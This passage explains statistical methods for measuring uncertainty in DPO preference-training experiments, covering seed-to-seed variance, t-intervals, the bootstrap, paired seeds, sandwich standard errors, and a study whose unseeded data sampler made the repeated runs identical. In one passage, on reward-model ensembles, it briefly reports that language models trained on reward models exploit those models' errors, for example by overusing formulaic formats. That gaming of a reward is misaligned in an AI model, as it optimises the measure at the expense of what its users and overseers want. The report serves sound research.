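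After training, they measured this dependence by counting how many decisions changed when they cut the reasoning off halfway, and how many changed when they replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. The dependence gap is the percentage of decisions changed by filler minus the percentage changed by cutting. A positive gap means that the first half of the reasoning helps preserve the original decision. Before training, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and cutting changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 points.

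Mendi and Bent trained three models with each reward, using different seeds. The gaps, in points, were:

| Reward | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 (p = 0.020) | −7.0 (p = 0.0015) | +11.0 (p < 0.001) |
| With the bonus | +8.0 (p < 0.001) | +11.0 (p < 0.001) | +6.3 (p = 0.0013) |

All six results are significant, because each test checks whether one trained model's gap differs from zero. With the first reward, however, the gap is negative in one run and positive in the other two. Someone who had trained only the second model would have reported that rewarding correct decisions reverses the effect of the reasoning, with a p-value of 0.0015, and someone who had trained only the third would have reported the opposite with even more confidence.

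Comparing the two rewards using one run of each would have been just as fragile. Of the nine possible pairs of runs, the bonus leads to a larger gap in six, a smaller gap in two and a tie in one. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run is the experimental unit for comparing rewards, and they extend this conclusion to preference optimisation. Their experiments used a method that samples new answers throughout training, which adds randomness that DPO avoids by training on fixed preference pairs. The principle still applies to DPO, although its runs may vary less.

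### The t-interval for several runs

Once an experimenter has trained a model $K$ times, the calculation is short. Each run contributes one number, its average mark over the test prompts. The 95% interval for the method's average score is

$$\bar{y} \pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the $K$ scores, $s$ is their standard deviation and $t_{K-1}$ is the multiplier from Student's t distribution, which grows quickly as the number of runs falls:

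| Runs | $t_{K-1}$ | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 $s$ |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 $s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 $s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 $s$ |

Three DPO runs in Li's study scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22% on GSM8K. The calculation goes as follows:

- The mean is 49.08.
- The deviations from the mean are 0.50, 0.35 and −0.86, and their squares sum to 1.11.
- Dividing by $K-1$, which is 2, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.75.
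- The standard error is 0.75/√3, or 0.43.
- Multiplying by 4.30 gives 1.85.

The interval is 49.1% plus or minus 1.9 points, or 47.2% to 50.9%. A multiplier of 1.96 would have given plus or minus 0.8 points. Li reports a standard deviation of 0.61, which comes from dividing the sum of squares by 3 instead of 2. Dividing by $K$ gives the spread of these scores, but on average it underestimates the spread of runs in general, most of all when there are few runs.

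This interval is for the method's average score. Someone who plans to train one model needs a wider range, because a single run will also deviate from that average. The standard prediction interval has a half-width of $s\,t_{K-1}\sqrt{1+1/K}$. For these scores that is 3.7 points, so a fourth run could plausibly score from 45.4% to 52.8%.

Both ranges apply only to the problems in the test. The choice of problems adds a standard error of up to 1.4 points, about three times the 0.43 from the runs. Allowing for both sources of error would widen the interval for the average score to roughly plus or minus 3 points. A paired comparison of two methods removes much of the variation due to the choice of problems, so the variation between runs matters more in that case.

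### What two runs can support

Two DPO runs of a larger model in the same study scored 16.45% and 12.43%. The mean is 14.44%, with a standard deviation of 2.84 points and a standard error of 2.01. With only two runs, the t multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.71, so the interval is plus or minus 25.5 points, from −11.1% to 40.0%. Accuracy can't be negative, so we can conclude only that the method's average is probably below 40%.

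The interval is so wide because two scores give only one difference from which to estimate the spread. In 8% of experiments with two runs, the scores fall so close together that the calculated standard deviation is less than a tenth of the true one. The interval must be wide enough to allow for such cases and still be right 95% of the time. An experimenter who knows from other experiments roughly how much runs vary could use that knowledge to justify a narrower interval.

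Two runs are still much better than one, because a gap of 4 points between them is a sign that the method may be unstable. The two scores can also serve as the ends of an interval, as long as its confidence level is stated correctly. If scores are equally likely to fall above or below the true average, two runs lie on opposite sides of it half the time, so the range from 12.43% to 16.45% is a 50% confidence interval.

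A few extreme runs can violate the t-interval's assumption that run scores are roughly normally distributed. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a language model 16 times by reinforcement learning with random rewards, an unusually erratic procedure. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems began at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 points on average. One run reached 80%, so the other 15 must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. An earlier version of the model, trained on the same answers with the same rewards, gained 0.6 points, so the later version's lead came entirely from that one run. An experimenter who trained only three models would have a more than 80% chance of missing a result that occurs once in 16 runs, and would then report an interval that was much too narrow.

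### Redrawing runs and prompts together

The t-interval leaves out the variation between prompts, but the bootstrap that Sellam and colleagues built includes it. The procedure starts from a table of marks with a row for each run and a column for each prompt:

1. Draw $K$ runs from the table with replacement.
2. Draw $n$ prompts with replacement, and use this same list of prompts for every run drawn.
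3. Average the marks in the selected rows and columns.
4. Repeat these steps thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare two methods, the experimenter uses the same redrawn prompts for both, draws each method's runs separately, and records the difference between the two averages each time.

Sellam and colleagues proved that this procedure works when the numbers of runs and prompts are both large. They had 25 runs of each method. Most DPO studies have thousands of prompts but at most a few runs, so they meet only the condition on prompts.

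The 95% bootstrap interval over Li's three DPO runs extends exactly from the lowest score to the highest, from 48.22% to 49.58%. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs with replacement. One gives the lowest score three times, and another gives the highest score three times. Each has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end. The bootstrap interval is less than two fifths as wide as the t-interval, and thousands more redraws wouldn't change it.

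The range of the three scores, presented as a 95% interval, contains the true average only 75% of the time if scores are equally likely to fall on either side of that average. In the other quarter of experiments, all three scores fall on the same side and the range misses the average. Redrawing the prompts as well widens the interval but doesn't correct the estimate of variation between runs. The error matters little when prompts cause most of the uncertainty, as they may for a single method's score on GSM8K. It matters more for paired comparisons between methods.

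Simulations support this. Colas and colleagues repeatedly drew two samples of scores from the same distribution and counted how often each test falsely detected a difference. The bootstrap's false-positive rate was far above 5% unless each sample had more than about 40 runs, and they advise against using it with fewer than 50. *Position* (2024), a study of reinforcement learning benchmarks, also found that bootstrap intervals often missed the true value when there were few seeds.

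*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) gives an example with five runs of each algorithm, where the bootstrap interval for the difference was 259 to 1,564 points. A t-test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.031, which corresponds to an interval starting at roughly 100. Both methods indicated a difference, but it looked much more secure with the bootstrap.

The t-test has limits too. When Colas and colleagues compared scores from a normal distribution with more variable scores from a skewed one, even the t-tests gave false positives about 10% of the time, and large samples didn't fix this. A t-interval is the better choice for three or five runs, but the experimenter should still publish the individual scores so that readers can see whether one is far from the rest.

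### Giving both methods the same seeds

An experimenter can pair runs by seed as well as by prompt, training both methods with seeds 1 to $K$ and taking the difference in score for each seed. If both methods have a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$ and their scores under the same seed have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the mean difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{K}$$

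With five runs per method and $\sigma$ at 2 points, the standard error of the difference is 1.26 points if the correlation is zero. A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 0.89, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 1.55. Using the same seeds for both methods therefore reduces the standard error only if seeds that give one method a higher score also tend to give the other a higher score.

With few runs, pairing can also widen the interval. A paired analysis estimates the spread from $K$ differences instead of $2K$ separate scores, so its t multiplier is larger. With three runs per method, the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30, and pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds about 0.58. This threshold falls to about 0.31 with five runs and 0.14 with ten.

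Li trained several methods with the same three seeds. Two of them were KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO, which has no reference model:

| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 |
| KTO | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 |
| SimPO | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 |

The DPO and KTO scores have a correlation of 0.85. KTO leads by an average of 2.1 points, with an interval of ±3.9 if the analysis pairs the runs by seed and ±4.8 if it doesn't. The DPO and SimPO scores have a correlation of −0.98, because DPO's worst seed was SimPO's best. DPO leads SimPO by 10.4 points, and pairing widens the interval from ±4.8 to ±7.3.

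Neither correlation is good evidence that seeds affect the methods in similar or opposite ways. Three pairs of unrelated scores have a correlation at least as strong as 0.85 in either direction about 35% of the time, and one at least as strong as 0.98 about 11% of the time. An experimenter should therefore decide whether to pair before seeing the scores, because choosing whichever interval turns out narrower would produce too many false alarms.

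Pairing works best when the two methods share something that strongly affects the result and varies from one repetition to the next. Sellam and colleagues took 25 BERT models and gave each one extra training on sentences with swapped pronouns, to reduce gender bias. The measure of bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 before this training and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. These ranges overlap, but comparing each model with its own earlier version showed an average fall of 0.162, with a p-value of 0.001.

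DPO runs usually start from the same weights whatever the seed, so pairing runs by seed can help only by matching the data order and the starting values of any adapter. Dodge and colleagues provide some evidence on how much such factors matter separately. On MRPC, the standard deviation of scores was 6.1 points over all runs, 5.8 among runs with the same initial weights and 5.9 among runs with the same data order. Sharing only one of the two would have made the scores only slightly more alike.

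They also report that the best and worst seeds differed significantly on every task. However, comparing the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds, chosen after seeing the results, would typically give a p-value near 0.01, so only the smallest of their eight p-values are convincing. Their experiments also didn't test whether a seed that does well with one loss function does well with another, and it may not.

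To pair runs, an experimenter should save the data order and the initial adapter weights and give both methods the same copies. Sharing only the seed number is not enough, because a program that draws one extra random number before shuffling will produce a different order. In each of 16 pairs of runs, Mao and colleagues gave the two versions of their model the same stored answers, rewards and initial adapter weights. Sharing these elements rules them out as explanations for a difference between the two methods, even if the paired scores turn out to be uncorrelated.

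## The case for counting uncertainty in the preference data

Every run trains on the same preference pairs, no matter how many seeds an experimenter uses. If those pairs happen to overstate how much people like long answers, all the models will write long answers and their scores may agree closely. Running more seeds can show that training is stable, but not how the model would have differed with other annotators or prompts. Someone who plans to use a DPO variant on newly collected pairs needs to know how much the result depends on the sample of pairs.

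A second dataset collected in the same way would have different prompts, answers and labels, and usually different annotators. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) treats each prompt, answer and label as a random draw. PRISM, a public preference dataset, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries (Liu, Lu and Sun, *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, 2025). Training normally pools everyone's labels as if all annotators had the same preferences, although *PEBS* (2026) reports that annotators use even a simple 0–100 rating scale differently. According to *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a recurring theme in research is that results depend heavily on the quality and distribution of the preference data.

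Comparing loss functions on one public dataset is fair to the methods, because they all use the same pairs, but the conclusion applies only to that dataset. Loss functions differ in how closely they fit individual labels, so a method that does well on one sample may do worse on a noisier one.

### Retraining on resampled pairs

Collecting several datasets would measure this variation directly, but few laboratories can afford to. The bootstrap imitates it with the pairs already collected:

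1. Draw prompts from the training set with replacement until there are as many as before, and take all the pairs that belong to each prompt drawn.
2. Train a model on these pairs from the usual starting weights, with a new seed.
3. Score the model on the same test prompts as the original model.
4. Repeat, and use the standard deviation of the scores as the standard error.

Drawing whole prompts keeps related pairs together, for the same reason that evaluators cluster related test questions. If the claim is meant to hold for other annotators, the experimenter should instead draw annotators, with all their labels. To cover both prompts and annotators, the experimenter can draw each separately and multiply the counts, so that a pair appears six times if its prompt is drawn twice and its annotator three times.

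Resampling annotators also means deciding whose average the result should describe. If a few people supplied most of the labels, an average over pairs mainly reflects their preferences, while an average over annotators counts everyone equally. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated one of its summary measures both ways, and the results differed by less than a point in every category, so the choice doesn't always matter. But the bootstrap can only resample what the dataset contains, so if a single language model supplied all the labels, it can't show what another annotator would have preferred.

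Each replicate requires a full training run, because the only sure way to find out what a model would learn from the redrawn pairs is to train it on them. An evaluator can resample test marks a thousand times in seconds, but a thousand replicates here would require training a thousand models. Estimating a standard error takes fewer replicates. With 10, the estimated standard deviation has a typical error of about 24%, which falls to 16% with 20 and 10% with 50. Having few replicates makes the estimate rough but not systematically too small, because each replicate redraws thousands of pairs, whereas the bootstrap over run scores redraws only three scores.

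Duplicated pairs are a more awkward problem. Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026) explain in *POETS* that the number of copies of each item in a large bootstrap sample follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. About 37% of items are therefore missing, 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% more often. In a model with few adjustable weights, two copies of a pair count double. A large network may memorise a pair that appears several times, and it trains on only 63% of the distinct pairs, so the replicates may score worse than a model trained on the full dataset. The experimenter should therefore use the replicates only to estimate the spread, and centre the interval on the original result. Before resampling, the experimenter should also set aside any pairs reserved for deciding when to stop training, or copies of one pair could end up in both the training and the reserved data.

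Another option is to train each replicate on a random half of the prompts, drawn without replacement, which avoids duplicates. A simple average varies exactly as much across random halves of one sample as across fresh samples of the full size, because the overlap between halves offsets the extra variation from their smaller size. For a trained model this is only an approximation, because a run on half the data also takes fewer steps and may depend more on its seed.

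### Separating data effects from seed effects

Replicates differ in both their data and their seeds. Reusing one seed number doesn't remove the seed's effect, because the same shuffle now puts different pairs in each position. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can train several seeds on each resampled dataset. With $K$ seeds per dataset, the variance of the datasets' mean scores is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y_j) = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{K}$$

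where $\bar y_j$ is the mean score on resampled dataset $j$, $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ is the standard deviation due to the data and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the run-to-run standard deviation. The spread within each dataset gives $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and subtraction gives $\sigma_{\text{data}}$.

In an invented example, an experimenter trains two seeds on each of ten resampled datasets. Scores from different seeds on the same dataset have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the ten dataset means have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The variance due to the data is 2.5² − 2²/2, or 4.25, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A single run on the original data then has a standard error of √(4.25 + 4), or 2.9 points. Averaging five seeds lowers it to 2.2, but adding more seeds cannot bring it below 2.1. With only ten datasets these estimates are rough, and the subtraction can give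 a negative variance, which the experimenter should treat as zero.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *Helping or Herding?*, a study of reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On the two tasks with preference pairs, the models' accuracy on familiar data had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models can have the same preference accuracy and still behave differently, so experimenters should measure the variation in the score they report.

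To compare two methods, the experimenter can train both on each resampled dataset and pair their scores, as with shared seeds.

### An interval without retraining

Statisticians rarely refit a model to get a standard error, because for many models a formula gives one from a single fit. DPO appears to qualify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes it as maximum likelihood estimation, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. The standard result for such estimates is the sandwich covariance:

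$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\,H^{-1} G\, H^{-1}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta), \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)^\top$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $N$ is the number of preference pairs, and $\hat\theta$ is the column of weights that minimises the average loss.
- $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$. Its gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ lists how fast that loss changes with each weight, and $\nabla^2 \ell_i$ is the matrix of its second derivatives.
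- $H$ is the average curvature, which is large if the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. $H^{-1}$ is its matrix inverse.
- $G$ measures how much the gradients vary from pair to pair. The symbol $\top$ turns a column into a row, so each product is a square matrix.
- $\hat V$ contains the estimated variances of the weights on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.

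The variance is smaller when the curvature is steep and larger when gradients vary a lot between pairs. *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) gives the general result behind the formula, which is that the estimation error is approximately normal in large samples under regularity conditions. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the pairs are independent, $G$ and $H$ are nearly equal and the formula reduces to $H^{-1}/N$. If the labels come in groups, the analyst sums the gradients within each annotator or prompt before multiplying, as in a clustered standard error.

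The simpler formula can work better in small samples. *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) simulated another kind of choice model with 50 to 200 observations, and the simpler intervals generally came closer to 95% coverage than the sandwich intervals.

The delta method turns uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about a score:

$$\text{SE}(s)^2 \approx \nabla s(\hat\theta)^\top\, \hat V\, \nabla s(\hat\theta)$$

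Here $s(\theta)$ is the score of a model with weights $\theta$, and $\nabla s$ lists how fast the score changes with each weight. For a win rate, the analyst can estimate $\nabla s$ by sampling answers, multiplying each answer's mark by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results.

### A model with only two answers

In a simple example, a model can only agree to a request (answer A) or decline it (answer B). It has one adjustable weight $\lambda$, the log-odds of choosing A, which is the same for every prompt. The reference model chooses A half the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and annotators prefer A in 600 of 1,000 pairs.

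Wills and colleagues show that the DPO loss is smallest when the model's predicted preferences match people's actual ones. Here the predicted probability that people prefer A is $\sigma(0.1\lambda)$, and the calculation goes as follows:

- Setting $\sigma(0.1\lambda)$ to 0.6 means that $0.1\lambda$ is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, so $\lambda$ is 4.05.
- Each label for A has a gradient of −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04, and each label for B has one of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. $G$ is therefore 0.6 × 0.0016 + 0.4 × 0.0036 = 0.0024.
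- The curvature is 0.1² × 0.6 × 0.4 for every pair, so $H$ is also 0.0024.
- The variance is 0.0024/(1,000 × 0.0024²) = 0.417, and the standard error is 0.65.

The 95% interval for $\lambda$ runs from 2.79 to 5.32. In terms of probability, the model chooses A about 98% of the time, with an interval of 94% to 99.5%. Applying the delta method directly to the probability would give 96.2% to 100.4%, which goes above 100%, so it is better to calculate the interval for the log-odds and convert its ends.

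This loss has a single minimum, so every seed gives the same model if training runs for long enough. An interval over seeds would therefore have zero width, although a different set of 1,000 labels could easily have led to a model that chooses B 5% of the time instead of 2%.

The interval also assumes 1,000 independent labels. Suppose instead that 50 annotators gave 20 labels each, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, the standard error is 1.10, and the interval for choosing A widens to between 87% and 99.8%.

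For $N$ independent labels, a share $p$ of which favour A, the standard error of the log-odds is

$$\text{SE}(\hat\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Reducing $\beta$ to a tenth therefore makes the standard error ten times as large. It multiplies $\lambda$ by ten as well, so the model becomes more decisive and the noise in the labels has a larger effect. The damage is worst when annotators are almost evenly divided. The probability of choosing A after training on 1,000 labels, with its 95% interval, is:

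| Labels for A | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 0.1 | $\beta$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.60 (0.57 to 0.63) | 0.98 (0.94 to 0.995) | above 0.999 (all above 0.999) |
| 520 | 0.52 (0.49 to 0.55) | 0.69 (0.39 to 0.89) | above 0.999 (0.01 to above 0.999) |

With 520 labels for A and $\beta$ at 0.01, the model almost always chooses A, but another sample of labels could have made it almost always choose B.

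The effect on the final score depends on the judge. If the judge prefers A in 52% of comparisons, as the annotators did, the interval for the win rate of the model with 520 labels and $\beta = 0.1$ against the reference model is only 49.8% to 50.8%, because neither answer is much better than the other. If the judge always prefers A, the interval is 45% to 69%. Both intervals count identical answers as half a win. Uncertainty in the preference data therefore matters most when the test rewards a quality for which the labels gave only weak evidence.

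### Why the formula fails for large networks

The sandwich formula needs the inverse of $H$, which doesn't exist if the loss is flat in some direction. An adapter typically multiplies two small matrices and adds the product to the existing weights. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the model unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction no matter how many pairs there are. Many other directions are nearly flat because an adapter can have millions of weights and a preference dataset only tens of thousands of pairs. An analyst can add a small constant to the curvature to make $H$ invertible, but the width of the interval may then depend on the constant.

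Large-sample theory offers little help with so many weights. *Profile-Kernel likelihood inference with diverging number of parameters* proves that the sandwich formula works for a family of regression models as the number of parameters grows, but only if the fourth power of that number becomes negligible compared with the number of observations. For 20 parameters, the fourth power is 160,000. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but DPO is still far from the settings in which proofs exist.

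The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, but practitioners usually stop DPO after a few passes through the data. Suppose training in the two-answer example stops when the log-odds have gone about halfway from 0 to 4.05. The label noise has then had only about half its effect, so fresh labels would change the log-odds with a standard error of roughly 0.3, but the formula still gives 0.63. Nika and colleagues prove that DPO converges in a simplified setting, with a remaining error proportional to $(1-\beta/N)^t$ after $t$ steps. Ignoring constants, this bound takes about 69,000 steps to halve when $\beta$ is 0.1 and there are 10,000 pairs. Training may converge much faster than the bound, but the bound guarantees little progress in a run of a few hundred steps.

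Sometimes the loss has no minimum. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, unlike the two-answer example, which has many labels for the same choice. A network flexible enough to fit every label can always reduce the loss by making its predictions more extreme, so its final weights depend on when training stops.

Finally, the sandwich formula describes small movements around one low point of the loss, but a large network's loss can have many, and different seeds or data may lead to different ones. The delta method also assumes that the score changes roughly linearly with the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* notes that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are for reward models built on deep networks. The formulas are more plausible for a model with a few adjustable weights on top of fixed features.

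### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory takes a different approach. It proves upper limits on a model's error that hold with high probability over the sample of pairs.

In the bound by Nika and colleagues, one part of DPO's shortfall is proportional to $d/(\beta N)$. Another part is proportional to $\beta$, because a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference. The best compromise is a $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d/N}$, so more data justify a smaller $\beta$. The proof assumes finite sets of prompts and answers, rewards that are linear in known features, a model whose log-probabilities are linear in known features apart from normalisation, and training that finds the exact minimum. Without the assumption about the model, the loss may not be smooth enough for the argument to work.

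Wills and colleagues' analysis allows for neural networks. Their bound on DPO's excess loss is the sum of four terms: the network's limited ability to represent people's rewards, the departure of preferences from the Bradley-Terry model, the network's flexibility relative to the number of pairs, and a margin for an unlucky sample. They assume that pairs are independent, rewards vary smoothly, no preferences are unanimous, and scores are clipped to a fixed range. They again assume that training reaches the exact minimum, although they can add a term for imperfect training.

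The second term doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Suppose 70% of people prefer a first answer to a second, and 70% prefer the second to a third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 84% must then prefer the first to the third. If only 70% do, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, and more labels won't change that. A confidence interval leaves this error out too, because the sandwich formula measures variation around the best-fitting weights, even when the best fit is poor.

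These bounds are far too loose to serve as confidence intervals. With scores clipped between −1 and 1, 10,000 pairs and 95% confidence, the margin for an unlucky sample is 0.058. Even if the other three terms were zero, preference accuracy would be guaranteed only to be within 34 points of the best possible. A million pairs would reduce this to 11 points. The bounds show which quantities matter, but they can't be used to determine whether a 2-point lead is real.

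Liu, Lu and Sun obtain confidence intervals for the rewards of individual answers. They model annotators whose reliability varies with characteristics such as age, and estimate the rewards and the reliability together. Their theory assumes that rewards are linear in a fixed number of known features, that the data are varied enough to determine every weight, and that the estimation starts close to the true values. The intervals can show whether one answer is clearly better than another, but not how well a DPO model would score on a test.

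### Methods that use uncertainty during training

Some methods estimate the uncertainty in preference data to train a better model. They do not supply an error bar for the result, although their names can suggest that they do.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose one such method in *LatentCP-DPO*. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's predictions into sets of plausible outcomes with a guaranteed error rate. The method first trains a pilot model on some of the labelled pairs. It then measures how improbable the labels in a second group are under the pilot model, and sets a threshold that, for example, 94% of them pass. For a new pair of answers, the labels that pass the threshold are treated as plausible and imply a range of plausible reward differences. The method then trains the final model on new prompts and answers without labels, assuming the worst case within each range.

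This makes the model more cautious. Ordinary DPO can always reduce its loss on a single label by pushing the predicted preference closer to 100%. LatentCP-DPO sets a lower target when only one label is plausible. For example, the target is 80% if the threshold passes 94% of labels and the ranges are meant to contain 70% of the true reward differences. If both labels are plausible, the target is 50%.

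The new method guarantees that its ranges contain the true reward difference in at least the chosen share of new comparisons, provided that the Bradley-Terry model holds and the new comparisons resemble the old ones. The guarantee doesn't cover the final model's score. In their main experiment, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rankings of six answers. The new method's sets of plausible rankings were 2.78% smaller than DPO's on average, and its preference accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. They used three seeds and a fixed division of the data, so the results don't show whether these small advantages would hold for another sample of rankings.

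Reward-model ensembles use disagreement in a similar way. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models, for instance by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, so that an answer earned a high reward only if most of the models scored it highly. Language models trained on these combined rewards exploited fewer errors than those trained on a single reward model. But the five models were trained on the same preference data and sometimes made the same errors. For example, assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. As with repeated DPO runs, agreement among models trained on the same pairs is weak evidence that the pairs were representative.

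POETS comes closer to a bootstrap of the training data. Menet and colleagues train an ensemble by reinforcement learning and imitate resampling by giving each answer a random Poisson weight, drawn separately for each member. The method uses the differences between members to decide which answers to try next. The members share most of their parameters, so an ensemble of 16 adds only 7.7% to the running time, but the differences between them leave out much of the variation that separate training runs would show.

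A paper can build uncertainty into its training method but leave it out of its published intervals. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) draws on a pool of 36,299 comparisons and trains auxiliary models on different parts of the data, but it computes its 95% intervals from 10,000 resamples of the test prompts alone. The paper correctly describes these intervals as conditional, since they treat the trained models, and therefore the preference pairs, as fixed.

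## How much DPO scores move between runs

Repeated training runs are worth their cost only if scores vary noticeably between them. If scores varied by only a tenth of a point, one run per method would be enough. The largest published measurement for DPO appears to be Li's preprint of March 2026, which covers 100 runs of DPO and its variants. A bug made some of the supposedly different runs identical, so the preprint's figures need careful reading.

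### Twenty loss functions with five seeds each

Li wrote one training program for all the methods so that they would differ only in their loss functions. The experiment used the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, an open model that solved 31.2% of the GSM8K test problems before this training. Li trained it with ordinary DPO and 19 other losses, using five seeds for each. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and training adjusted all the model's weights instead of training an adapter. Each loss used the default settings from the paper that proposed it.

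Li scored every model on the 1,319 test problems and always took the most likely word. These are eight of the 20 results, in percentage points:

| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
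| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both methods vary equally. For ORPO, which combines preference training with ordinary supervised training, the standard error of the lead is √(0.60²/5 + 2.27²/5), or 1.05 points. The lead of 4.12 points is 3.9 times the standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.013.

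That p-value would normally count as significant for a single comparison, but 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average if all the losses were equally good. Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and so requires a p-value below 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO after the correction, and it is worse. Li concludes that no variant beats ordinary DPO and advises practitioners to use ordinary DPO. Li also compares the result with earlier research on image generators, in which most variants of a popular method did no better than the original under controlled conditions.

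The experiment did not establish that any variant is better. The 95% interval for ORPO's lead over DPO runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, but correcting for 19 comparisons widens it to roughly −2 to 10. ORPO might therefore be no better than DPO on this test, or much better.

The standard deviations may be more useful to other researchers than the ranking. Their median over the 20 losses is 2.2 points. If two equally good methods both have that standard deviation, single runs of each will differ by more than 2.1 points half the time. A paper that compares one run of each could easily report such a gap as an improvement.

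Some losses also seem to vary more between runs than others. The six with the highest averages have standard deviations of 0.60 to 1.80 points, compared with 2.47 to 5.13 for the seven that rank just below DPO. Losses that train this model badly may also train it less consistently, although SimPO has the lowest average and an ordinary spread. But five runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation. Bartlett's test, a standard check for unequal variances, gives a p-value of about 0.06 on the published figures, so the evidence that the losses differ in stability is suggestive at best.

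### The seed that never reached the data

Li found the fault after the first experiments, in which three different seeds had given exactly the same score. It arose as follows:

1. PyTorch, the software library that Li used, has a component called DistributedSampler that decides the order in which training examples reach the model. It shuffles them with its own seed, which is 0 unless the program supplies another.
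2. Li's program accepted a training seed, such as 42, 123 or 456, but did not pass it to the sampler. Every run therefore saw its examples in the order that seed 0 produces.
3. Nothing else in these runs depended on the seed. They all started from the same pretrained weights, had no new layer or adapter to initialise, and did their arithmetic in the same way.
4. Every update to the weights was therefore the same in each run, and the three runs produced the same model three times.

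DPO scored 51.18% with all three seeds. A reader who saw only the standard deviation of zero might have concluded that DPO was perfectly stable. Among the methods that train on fixed data, only IPO on a smaller model with 0.5 billion weights varied between seeds. One seed gave 34.19% and the others gave 34.65%, a difference of six problems.

This kind of fault is easy to miss because the program runs normally and the scores look reasonable. Li suspects that it affects other studies too. An experimenter can check for it by starting two runs with different seeds and confirming that their weights differ after a few updates. Comparing final scores is less reliable because different models can get the same score. On the 0.5-billion-weight model, DPO and supervised fine-tuning produced different models that both scored 33.97%.

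The fault also affects Li's largest comparison, in which SimPO came first among models with 7 billion weights. Li reports a spread of exactly zero for DPO, SimPO and supervised fine-tuning. Those runs trained adapters, which normally start from random values, so the seed evidently failed to change those values as well. Li did not repeat the runs after fixing the program, so the ranking at that size effectively rests on one run per method.

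### The reruns

Li then passed the seed to the sampler and retrained five methods on the 1.5-billion-weight model, with three seeds each. All five reported spreads, like the 0.61 for DPO discussed earlier, divide by the number of runs, $K$. Using $K-1$ makes them 22% larger. The last column gives the spreads from the experiment with 20 losses, which did not include supervised fine-tuning:

| Method | Score before the fix | Mean of three reruns | Spread as reported | Spread with $K-1$ | Spread over five seeds |
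|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66 | 54.36 | 0.59 | 0.72 | |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
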